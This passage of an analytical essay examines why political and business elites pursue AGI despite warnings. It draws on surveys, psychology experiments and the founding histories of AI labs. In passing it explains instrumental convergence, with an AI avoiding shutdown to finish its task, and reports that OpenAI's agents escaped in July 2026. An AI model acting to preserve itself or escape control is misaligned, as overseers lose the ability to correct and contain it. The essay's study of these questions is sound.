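A security job may therefore affect how officials respond to warnings mainly by reminding them of the rival. An intelligence analyst reads about Chinese weapons every morning, while a citizen thinks about them when a pollster brings them up. If that is the whole effect, officials and citizens would respond in much the same way when thinking about China, but officials think about China far more often.

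### Officials with no enemy to watch

Local politicians hold public office but have no responsibility for national security. If officials want to build AGI because of their security roles, county commissioners and town councillors should react to AI much as the public does.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of random samples of local officials in 2022 and 2023, with just over 500 people each time. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the second group had seen much better evidence of what AI could do. In 2022, 37 percent expected the effects of AI up to 2100 to be positive and 35 percent expected them to be negative. A year later, 22 percent expected positive effects and 55 percent negative ones. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, and from 43 to 68 percent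 among Republicans.

The 2023 figures are much closer to the public's than to those of technical experts. In Pew's surveys, 17 percent of adults and 56 percent of experts expected good effects. The questions cover different time spans, and Hatz and colleagues also used their question about 2100 in an experiment, which may have affected the percentages. Still, these officials saw AI become more powerful and responded by asking for rules.

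About 72 percent of the officials were men, 87 percent were white, two-thirds had a college degree and most were over 60. White men usually worry less about hazards than other people do. If demographics alone explained elite optimism, these officials should have been optimistic too.

Across both years, 56 percent of them also expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely. That is close to the 54 percent of security professionals who told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Unlike a county commissioner who shares that fear, however, a general has a budget for responding to it.

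The distance explanation predicts the same result, so this result does not favor the role explanation. Like most of the public, local officials cannot build AGI, and few can expect a large share of the gain. Most thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. People can also want both to regulate AI and to beat China, as many members of the public do.

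Members of Congress would make a better comparison. They all have some power over AI policy, but only some sit on the armed services committees. If security roles matter, members who join one of those committees should become keener on racing than colleagues who wanted a seat but did not get one.

### Same post, different advice

In 2025, RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the American military, ran an exercise in which every participant had the same role of advising the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of the exercise. In the scenario, participants received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party was starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for the government's support.

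The participants disagreed about what to do. Those who thought falling behind China was a greater threat than any danger to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Although they all had the same role, their advice varied with their beliefs about the danger, much as anyone's would. Some participants may have picked a policy first and then found beliefs to justify it. Players in a game don't face an inquiry afterwards, so Predd and colleagues could not observe the pressure that is supposed to make officials race.

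Some professionals in the field reject the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, argues that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, rather than to winning the race or slowing it. Mark Beall, who used to work on AI policy at the Pentagon, said in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that only a fool would confidently dismiss the warnings of the people building AGI. He described competition with China as only the first of two races.

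Governments also employ people to study the risks of advanced AI, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. The institute helped develop exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The institute's work counts against Karnofsky's impression of government culture in general, but it fits the role explanation, since a job that can make people want to acquire a threat could also, if defined differently, make them want to contain it. However, people who apply to such an institute were probably worried already, just as people who join an army may already think in terms of enemies.

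To separate a job's effect on people's opinions from the opinions they already held, researchers need to follow people as they change jobs. The psychologist Seymour Lieberman did this in a factory in the 1950s. He surveyed the workers, then surveyed them again after 23 had become foremen and 35 had become union stewards. The new foremen had become friendlier to management, and the new stewards to the union. When a recession later sent eight of the foremen back to their old jobs, their opinions largely returned to what they had been.

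Those changes are hard to explain by the kind of person who becomes a foreman, since the same people changed their minds twice. But the workers were taking sides in disputes they saw every day, so their changes don't show that a new job would also change someone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

The few former officials who have written about AI still seem to see it as a rivalry between countries after they leave government. In May 2026 Dean Ball and a co-author from the other party, who had guided AI policy under a different president, published a newspaper essay titled *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*. They warned that the country had no strong plan to protect itself from AI's profound dangers, but they still described the country as competing with authoritarian powers for control of AI's future. They may have learned to see AI this way in government,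 or this view may have led them to work there.

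## Do elites trust their own ability to control the technology?

People who describe AGI as a contest with authoritarian powers usually assume that it would be safer in their own country's hands than in a rival's. According to the perceived control explanation, assumptions like this let elites agree that AGI could kill everyone and still build it, because they imagine the accident happening in someone else's laboratory.

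Many drivers feel much the same way about cars, which they know are deadly in other people's hands. But a careful driver can lower his own chance of dying, whereas extinction would kill careful and careless developers alike. So a founder who trusts his own lab still doesn't feel safe, but that trust makes him think everyone will be safer if he wins.

As before, *q* is the chance that a rival builds AGI if the founder holds back. If only the first AGI matters, building it himself lowers the total risk when

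*p*(own) < *q* × *p*(rival).

In the earlier example, every lab's AGI carried a 10 percent risk, *q* was 90 percent, and the head of a lab added 1 point of risk by going ahead. Suppose he wrongly believes that his own AGI would carry a 5 percent risk and a rival's would carry 15 percent. He thinks that holding back would leave a risk of 13.5 percent, so he believes he is removing 8.5 points of risk when he is actually adding 1. With those beliefs, he would build even if he thought a rival was only 34 percent likely to go ahead.

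Researchers could look for this bias by asking the heads of AI labs how likely a catastrophe is if their own lab builds AGI first, and how likely it is if a rival does. If the explanation is right, the two answers should differ widely, and the gap should persist among senior staff who own no shares.

### Rolling the die yourself

*Illusory Control* (Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether power by itself inflates people's sense of control. In the first experiment, some participants recalled having power over another person, and others recalled someone having power over them. All then chose whether to roll a die themselves or let someone else do it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008), everyone in the high-power group chose to roll it, compared with 58 percent of the low-power group.

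Who rolls a die doesn't affect how it lands, so Fast concluded that power makes people feel in control even of pure chance. But each group had only about a dozen people, so the choices of about five people account for the whole difference. Someone who has just remembered being in charge may also feel like doing things herself, without believing that her roll will be luckier.

The second experiment is closer to a chief executive's situation. Fast and colleagues told participants they would play either a manager or a subordinate, then had them read about an organisation and rate their control over various outcomes. The managers claimed more control, including over things no manager could control, and this feeling statistically accounted for their greater optimism. In a third experiment, illusory control also helped explain why people who felt powerful had higher self-esteem and were keener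 to act. A fourth ruled out the possibility that power had merely put people in a good mood.

If the result is right, the head of an AI lab could make a similar mistake. His real authority over budgets and staff may lead him to feel he also controls a machine that doesn't take orders the way employees do.

The recall task has fared poorly in later studies. In 2006 Adam Galinsky, one of Fast's co-authors, and his colleagues used it in an experiment on 42 students. Those who had written about having power were worse at realising that a stranger would miss the sarcasm in an email. When other psychologists repeated the experiment at about 20 sites with 2,969 people, the two groups gave almost identical answers. Another experiment had found that people made to feel powerful became much better at golf and darts, but *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* concluded that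 power may have little or no effect on such skills.

Social priming experiments as a whole have replicated even worse. In these experiments, a small cue or memory is supposed to change how people behave afterwards. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 70 close replications of 49 findings. When the team included at least one of the original researchers, 12 of 18 replications found a significant effect in the original direction. None of the 52 replications by independent teams did.

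Supporters of the recall task can cite Lammers et al., who found that it affects people's confidence only when memories of power come to mind easily, which may vary between groups of participants. The two sides sometimes disagree about whether a replication failed. After Mayiwar and Lai repeated a different power experiment in 2019, the original researchers answered in *Social and Personal Power* that the new results largely supported theirs, and blamed altered instructions for the lack of an effect on people's readiness to act.

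If Lammers et al. are right, the effect should be strong in people who run large organisations, since they can easily recall having power. The manager experiment also avoids some of the criticism because participants expected to hold a role rather than remembering one. But one old experiment with people who were not actually managers is not enough to show that power distorts real managers' judgment. Repeating the die experiment with several hundred people would be a cheap way to start.

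### Lucky tickets and early wins

People can also overestimate their control without having power over others. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013) combined experiments on this illusion and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, meaning that the average person in the condition meant to produce the illusion feels more in control than about 73 percent of the comparison group. But the experiments measured such different things that they may not all have been studying the same illusion.

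The most famous of these experiments can be explained without an illusion of control. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than people who had received one at random. Textbooks took this to mean that choosing makes people feel more likely to win. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) tested this idea in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either picked three numbers from one to six or got three from a computer, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. Those who picked averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of a 50-cent bonus on their number.

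Klusowski and colleagues occasionally found a difference, but they traced it to people's existing beliefs. Suppose 30 of 100 people think the middle of three tickets is lucky. If all 100 can choose, those 30 take the middle ticket and feel confident. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only about 10 of them get it. The choosers look more confident as a group, even though choosing hasn't changed anyone's beliefs.

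Founders of AI companies choose their labs in a similar way. A researcher who already believes that one method will keep AGI safe may start a company to pursue it. He will then trust his own lab more than others because of that earlier belief, not because he is in charge. Unlike lottery tickets, which all have the same odds, labs can also differ in how safe they are.

Early success can mislead people about their own skill. In a 1975 experiment, Ellen Langer and Jane Roth had people predict coin tosses and rigged the results so that everyone had the same number of wins, but some had more near the start. The early winners thought they were better at predicting. According to FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, which tracks attempts to repeat the experiment, one online replication succeeded with a smaller effect than expected and another had mixed results.

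Early wins also turn many people into elites. If 1,000 entrepreneurs each started five companies with a 50 percent chance of success, about 31 of them would succeed all five times through luck alone. Investors would compete to fund those 31, who would have good reason to think they were unusually good at making difficult things work. Real entrepreneurs differ in ability, so the successful ones are probably better than average as well as luckier. But founders building a payments company or a rocket can fail many times and learn from it, and they might not get that chance if an AGI escaped their control.

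*Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002) provides the closest evidence on whether elites trust their own ability to control the technology. Optimistic bias is the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to other people. In a meta-analysis of 27 separate samples, people who felt more control over an event had more of this bias. The causation could run either way, since someone who feels safe may infer that they must be in control. The strength of the relationship also depended on people's nationality, whether they were students and how researchers measured the bias, so the result for a student in one country is a poor guide to a chief executive in another.

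### Real executives

Studies have found executives overconfident about matters in their own field. Between 2001 and 2011, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey repeatedly asked American financial executives for a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside those ranges only 36 percent of the time. This was misplaced certainty rather than an illusion of control, since none of the executives thought they could control the market. Still, someone this sure about a familiar subject may be just as sure about an untested safety plan.

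In 1987, James March and Zur Shapira reviewed interviews with managers and described an attitude closer to illusory control. The managers distinguished taking risks from gambling. They believed a skilled person could reduce a risk by gathering information and working on the problem, rather than accept odds set by someone else. This attitude helps a manager deal with a late delivery. But when AI researchers say they don't know how to control a superhuman system, the same manager may hear a description of work still to be done.

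A founder who believes he can control AGI might be right. A lab can reduce the danger by testing its systems thoroughly and keeping them off the internet, so the outcome isn't pure chance like the roll of a die, where any sense of control is an illusion. But nobody knows how much control over AGI is possible, so nobody can say exactly how far a founder overrates his own. It is easier to show that founders as a group are biased, because if the heads of five labs each say that theirs is the safest, at least four are wrong.

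Heads of state are harder to study because, although they hold more power than any executive, fewer of them know enough about AI to have a view on their own ability to control it. When President Trump said in 2026 that the risk could be managed, he may have been trusting American engineers rather than himself.

### Passengers

The same psychology could explain why publics are so alarmed. Starting in the 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how familiar, deadly and controllable they were. In one comparison, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings followed how many deaths each hazard caused a year. Laypeople gave more weight to how a hazard might kill them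 and whether they could do anything about it.

Slovic found that people judged a hazard to be worse, and wanted it regulated more strictly, when they felt they could not control it. AGI fits this description for nearly everyone outside the industry. They did not choose to have it built, and they can't lower their own risk from it as a driver can by slowing down or a smoker can by quitting.

Hazards that people can't control also tend to inspire dread, threaten to kill many people at once, and benefit some people while endangering others. Slovic grouped these qualities as "dread risk" because people's ratings of them rose and fell together. AGI warnings describe all of them, so a survey can't easily show that lack of control alone frightens people. Unfairness, which is part of the distance explanation, might frighten them just as much.

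The distance and control explanations predict different responses. If citizens oppose AGI because they expect no share of the gain, paying them should win their support without changing how dangerous they think it is. If lack of control frightens them, they should think it less dangerous once they have a say. Researchers could describe the same AGI project to two randomly assigned groups and tell only one that citizens would vote before each more powerful system went into use. If that group rated the project less dangerous than the other group did, the result would support the control explanation. The researchers would have to say that the vote could not make the systems safer, because otherwise people could reasonably expect it to stop the most dangerous ones.

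### The founders who read the warnings first

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI knew about the dangers of AGI years before most business leaders had heard of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and one of the first people to warn about AGI, co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the subject. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, commented on a blog where Yudkowsky wrote, and the institute gave him a prize for his research. At the institute's 2010 conference, Legg and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, who became the first major investor in DeepMind, which they were founding with Mustafa Suleyman. In 2011, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

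Sam Altman's case is better documented. He followed his 2015 blog post warning about superhuman machine intelligence with a second one proposing regulation, which shows more of how he thought about control. He wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He wanted governments to monitor AI projects and to require precautions such as developing advanced systems on computers cut off from any network. He also wanted the first superhuman system to have a built-in rule against harming humanity, though he admitted that nobody knew how to write one. He was not very optimistic that the precautions would prevent anything except accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link.

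Sam Altman probably did not have an inflated sense of his own ability to control AI. Yet in May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing it, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with several others that December.

Altman doubted that anyone could control AGI, but he still thought some people would be better than others at trying. The inequality requires only that comparison. A founder who put the risk at 40 percent if his own lab built AGI and 60 percent if a rival did would be terrified, but would still build it if he thought the rival at least 67 percent likely to go ahead. So perceived control can explain why frightened people build AGI, if it means trusting oneself more than others. The experiments with dice and lottery tickets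 tested a different belief, that one can control the outcome at all.

The founders of OpenAI soon began to distrust one another in the same way, and people who did not trust the existing labs with AGI kept starting new ones. In September 2017, during negotiations over the company's future, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, but worried that the proposed structure could give Musk himself absolute control over AGI. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with colleagues who shared his concerns about safety.

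Some AI lab founders may have been right about their rivals, and starting a more careful lab may have been their best option. Others may have wanted to be in charge and used distrust of their rivals as a respectable reason. Founders with either motive would call their competitors reckless, so we can't tell from what they write about one another which motive was stronger.

Their public appeals for regulation are just as hard to interpret. Gregory, in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that Musk urged a meeting of American governors in 2017 to regulate AI before it was too late. Less than a week earlier, Sutskever had emailed him about OpenAI's path to dominance, with the line "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage." Musk was still funding the company. His appeal may suggest that he didn't completely trust OpenAI, since the rules would have bound it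 too. But they would also have bound Google, so he could have wanted them while trusting only himself.

### Would they have built it without the warnings?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AGI companies, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

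Altman knew firsthand how OpenAI was founded, but he also had a reason to exaggerate Yudkowsky's role. By 2023 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed, and crediting him with their existence was a way to tease him. Altman also made the remark more than seven years after the founding, so the story may have been embellished over time.

The case is weaker still for DeepMind. Legg was already an AGI researcher who had helped popularise the term, and he seems to have belonged to the same small circle as Yudkowsky rather than been converted by him. The Singularity Institute's clearest contribution was giving Legg and Hassabis a chance to meet Thiel, which a conference about the benefits of AGI could also have done.

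Commercial interest would probably have produced something like these companies eventually. In 2012 a neural network beat its competitors by a wide margin at recognising images, and within two years Google and Facebook were hiring the leading researchers in the field. The warnings probably had more effect on who built AI companies, and how soon, than on whether anyone built them. But a few years could matter a great deal to people who needed the time to make AI safe.

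The founders are also a biased sample of the people who heard the warnings. Thousands of people read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Altman recommended in his first post, and very few of them started an AI lab. Most could not have raised the money, so their not starting one is little evidence about the effect of confidence. Yudkowsky is a more useful comparison because he once wanted to build AGI as much as any founder. He helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but stopped wanting to after concluding that neither he nor anyone else knew how to make one safe. This fits the explanation, though the case of one unusual man can't establish it.

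### Control over what?

The Pew surveys seem to be evidence against the idea that people who know AI well feel in control of it. McClain and colleagues found that 57 percent of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, compared with 55 percent of adults. If expertise made people feel in control, far fewer experts should have wanted more control.

But Pew asked about people's control over their own exposure to AI, such as whether a bank uses it to judge their loan application. An engineer may be sure she can train a system to behave well but be unable to stop her insurer from using a bad one. A hermit who never touches a computer has nearly complete control over his exposure to AI, but he would still die in an AGI catastrophe. Pew's result is therefore evidence against experts feeling generally in control, but it doesn't show whether the head of a lab trusts himself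 with AGI.

Control over the technology can mean control over its development or over its behavior. The head of a lab decides whether to train a new system, who works on it and when to release it, but making those decisions doesn't give him control over what the system will do. People who warn about AGI say nobody has that second kind of control. Someone who makes every important decision about a project could easily come to feel that he has also decided how it will turn out. Researchers could test this by asking executives separately how much say they have over building AGI and how sure they are that the finished system would obey them, then checking whether those with the most say are also the most sure.

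Accidents are another way to test this trust. A founder who trusts only his own lab should see a rival's accident as confirming his view, and perhaps as a reason to hurry. An accident at his own lab should shake him much more. Altman talked of slowing down after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, but any chief executive would have to say something similar in that position, so his remark is weak evidence that he had lost confidence in himself. Comparing how much each lab slowed its own work after its own accidents and after its rivals' would provide better evidence.

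## Does knowing more about AI make people calmer or more alarmed?

According to the exposure explanation, the split between elites and publics depends on what people know about AI. Elites may be the ones missing something, in which case a founder who trusts himself with AGI might lose some of that trust if he learned more about how AI systems go wrong. It may instead be the public that knows too little, and a citizen who dreads AGI might dread it less if she learned how the systems work.

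One explanation is that experts worry less about AI because they understand it, while the public fears it out of ignorance. An engineer who has spent years debugging language models thinks of them as software, while her neighbour thinks of films about killer robots. Pew found a 39-point gap in optimism between experts and other adults, which fits this explanation. If this is right, a course in machine learning should reassure people.

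In the alarming version, elites have learned what AI can do but not how it could fail, partly because, as Karnofsky says, power is easier to grasp than danger. A minister may have watched a dozen demonstrations of AI writing code without being told why a system that behaves well in tests might behave differently afterwards. If this version is right, hearing that explanation should frighten him.

Both versions could be true, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Someone can know how to train a neural network without having read anything about how a very capable one might escape control, or know the arguments about escape without being able to code.

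The public mostly expects AI to advance more slowly than experts do, which weakens the argument that killer-robot films have given people an exaggerated idea of the technology. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a forecasting project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the public expected less progress than experts in 71 percent of forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI might assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median guess was 10 percent.

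### What AI researchers say about extinction

If knowing more about AI makes people calmer, the people who build it should think a catastrophe very unlikely. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about this four times since 2016. For the latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio, the median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts combined three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

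Campaigners sometimes shorten the question when they cite the answers. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, said the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But that 10 percent also includes futures in which people survive and lose control.

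Many researchers are optimistic about AI but still see a serious risk. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent thought that good outcomes from machines that outperform people were more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all the researchers held both views. The results were similar in a small survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 percent of them expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and about 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk within five years. Those shares add up to about 112 percent, so at least 12 percent of the researchers must have held both views.

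Researchers differ from the public more clearly on speed. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic, and 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, only 8 percent of the public said AI was developing too slowly. The questions differ and were asked nearly two years apart, so some researchers may have changed their minds since. But half the researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, so a belief that the danger is negligible does not fully explain why they are keener than the public to press ahead.

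Other researchers doubt that these probabilities mean much. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Portfolio reports that only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can think extinction is possible and still worry more about fake videos. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of researchers were seriously concerned about false information, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Still, a person convinced of a one-in-ten chance of losing everything would likely mention it first. Some researchers probably give a number when a survey asks for one and rarely think about it otherwise.

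Other alarming figures depend on a low threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to become catastrophic within five years. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much.

The AI Impacts survey is also weak evidence of what the people closest to AGI think. Only about 10 percent of those invited replied, and the leading companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find researchers, so their staff are probably underrepresented. The Los Angeles Times reported that Jacob Coxon, who had just quit one of these companies in protest, wrote that his fellow developers sincerely think AI could wipe out humanity this decade.

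Even leading experts on neural networks disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause extinction, while LeCun puts the chance below 1 percent and, according to TVW, has called centralised control of AI the biggest danger.

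### Experts who have not read the safety research

Perhaps the calm experts know less about how AI could fail. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four ideas from ordinary machine learning and four from safety research, then said how far they agreed with nine statements about AGI.

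Many of the experts knew little about AI safety research. One idea in that field is instrumental convergence, the tendency of an intelligent system to pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping itself running, whatever its final goal is. For example, a system told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Only 21 percent of the experts knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

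In the survey, experts who were less familiar with safety ideas tended to be less concerned. Of those who knew little about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15 percent of those who knew it well. However, the most concerned experts were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, which gives a little support to the idea that knowing more about AI makes people calmer.

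The link between unfamiliarity and low concern appears weak in Field's data, although he calls it strong. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief (the correlation squared). Indifference was also uncommon, since 77 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

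Self-selection is a bigger problem. People who fear AGI have a reason to read about its dangers, so fear could lead to knowledge as easily as the reverse. Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey, and they had presumably applied because they were already worried. Their answers may account for much of the result. About 26 of the 111 experts knew scalable oversight well, and about 4 of those trusted the off switch. As a group, the 10 or so safety researchers almost all distrusted it. If all of them were among the 26 and none trusted it, then about 4 of the other 16 knowledgeable experts did, or 25 percent, compared with 41 percent of the experts who didn't know scalable oversight well. With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce that gap.

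Familiarity with a term is also a poor measure of understanding. Fifty-one percent of the experts agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most did not know the name for the idea.

The survey included a small experiment that avoids self-selection. Field randomly gave each expert one of four short readings. Three were about the dangers of technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the readings about danger raised concern no more than the *WIRED* article did. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes of reading is also little exposure for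 someone who has spent ten years in the field.

### An evening at Harvard

Longer exposure had more effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, then took questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed the same survey before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if nobody restrains the companies, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

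| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as the alarming version predicts, and became much more confident in them. People who already knew the arguments heard little new, so they had less reason to change theirs. The drop among the experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

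Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the topic gave about the same estimates as people who knew little. If both groups had started at about 50 percent, those who knew little would have finished at 62 percent and those who knew a lot at 46. Perhaps the less informed group's estimates will fall again as they hear more objections, which would mean that people become alarmed when they first learn about the topic and calmer as they learn more. Kestin and Soares would have had to ask them again months later to find out.

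Everyone in the audience had chosen to hear about a book with an apocalyptic title, and their starting estimate of 50 percent was ten times the median that AI researchers gave in 2023. Some may have given higher answers afterwards to be polite, even though the answers were anonymous. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the speaker co-wrote it. The result therefore shows that such a talk can alarm interested people in the short run, but it is weaker evidence of how fund managers would react to the same talk.

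Kestin and Soares also asked the audience whether they agreed with the 2023 extinction statement that Hinton and Altman signed, which calls for making the risk a global priority. Before the talk 93 percent agreed, and afterwards 96 percent did. Two earlier polls with the same wording found less agreement. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, and in 2024 about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

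The 30-point gap between voters and Harvard students doesn't show that knowing more about AI makes people calmer, because neither poll tested what people knew about it. A history student at Harvard may know no more about neural networks than a plumber does. The students were also younger, answered a year later and could expect good careers in an economy that AI makes richer, so the gap might be explained equally well by how much each group expects to gain. Some voters may also simply agree with any statement from a pollster that sounds sensible.

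### Less magic, less enthusiasm

Consumer researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) combined data from several countries with six further studies and found that people who understood less about how AI works were typically more willing to use it. AI seemed magical to them, especially when it did something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem, and this awe made them want to use it. They did not think AI was more capable or less frightening than other people did.

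This finding challenges the idea that education would win the public over to AI. But Tully and her colleagues studied people's interest in AI products, not their fear of AI, and an engineer who no longer finds AI magical might lose both her awe and her dread of it. Their result also can't explain the gap Pew found, because AI experts are surely the people who know the most about AI, and they are far more optimistic than the public.

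People's views on AI may depend more on who employs them than on how much they know about it. Tech Brew (2025) describes a survey of AI researchers that concluded that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people further from the research are more enchanted with AI. Yet 25 percent of AI industry researchers thought companies should be free to train on any public data, compared with 20 percent of the British public, while academics who study AI sided with the public. Academics and industry researchers both know the technology well, but only the industry researchers work for companies that need the data.

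Experts on an earlier technology, nanotechnology, worried more than the public about some of its risks. In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and his colleagues compared 363 leading American nanotechnology scientists with 1,015 members of the public. More than 30 percent of the scientists were concerned that the technology might harm human health, compared with 20 percent of the public, and 20 percent of the scientists feared new kinds of pollution, compared with 15 percent of the public. The public worried more about losing jobs and privacy. The scientists were still more optimistic about the benefits overall.

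The scientists worried more about risks that took technical knowledge to see. Loss of control over AGI looks like such a risk, since a layperson can more easily imagine losing her job to a machine than why a machine would resist correction. If AGI follows the same pattern, teaching people about it would make them worry more about loss of control and perhaps less about other things.

Information can also divide people. In 2009 Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave some Americans a balanced account of nanotechnology's risks and benefits and gave others none. Those who read nothing had similar opinions whatever their values. Among those who read the account, people with a favourable attitude to business and markets became more positive about nanotechnology, and people who cared more about equality became more negative. An investor and a trade unionist who attended the same lecture on AGI might likewise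 disagree more afterwards, because each remembered the points that suited them.

### Telling politicians

A briefing changes what a politician knows without changing her job. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent extinction from superintelligence, has briefed politicians on a large scale in Britain. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser García Martínez, covers meetings from late 2024 to May 2025, most of which she led with a colleague. ControlAI's sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 first briefings. Legislators attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. Of the politicians, 42 percent were from the House of Commons, 35 percent from the House of Lords and 22 percent from the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

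Few of the politicians ControlAI briefed seem to have known much about the risk beforehand. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, told The Epoch Times that "most lawmakers still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers", according to California Insider. ControlAI asked the politicians it met to support a public statement about the risk. By its own count, it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians, and more than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign, including a former minister for AI. If most of the supporters attended a briefing, roughly two-thirds of those briefed signed.

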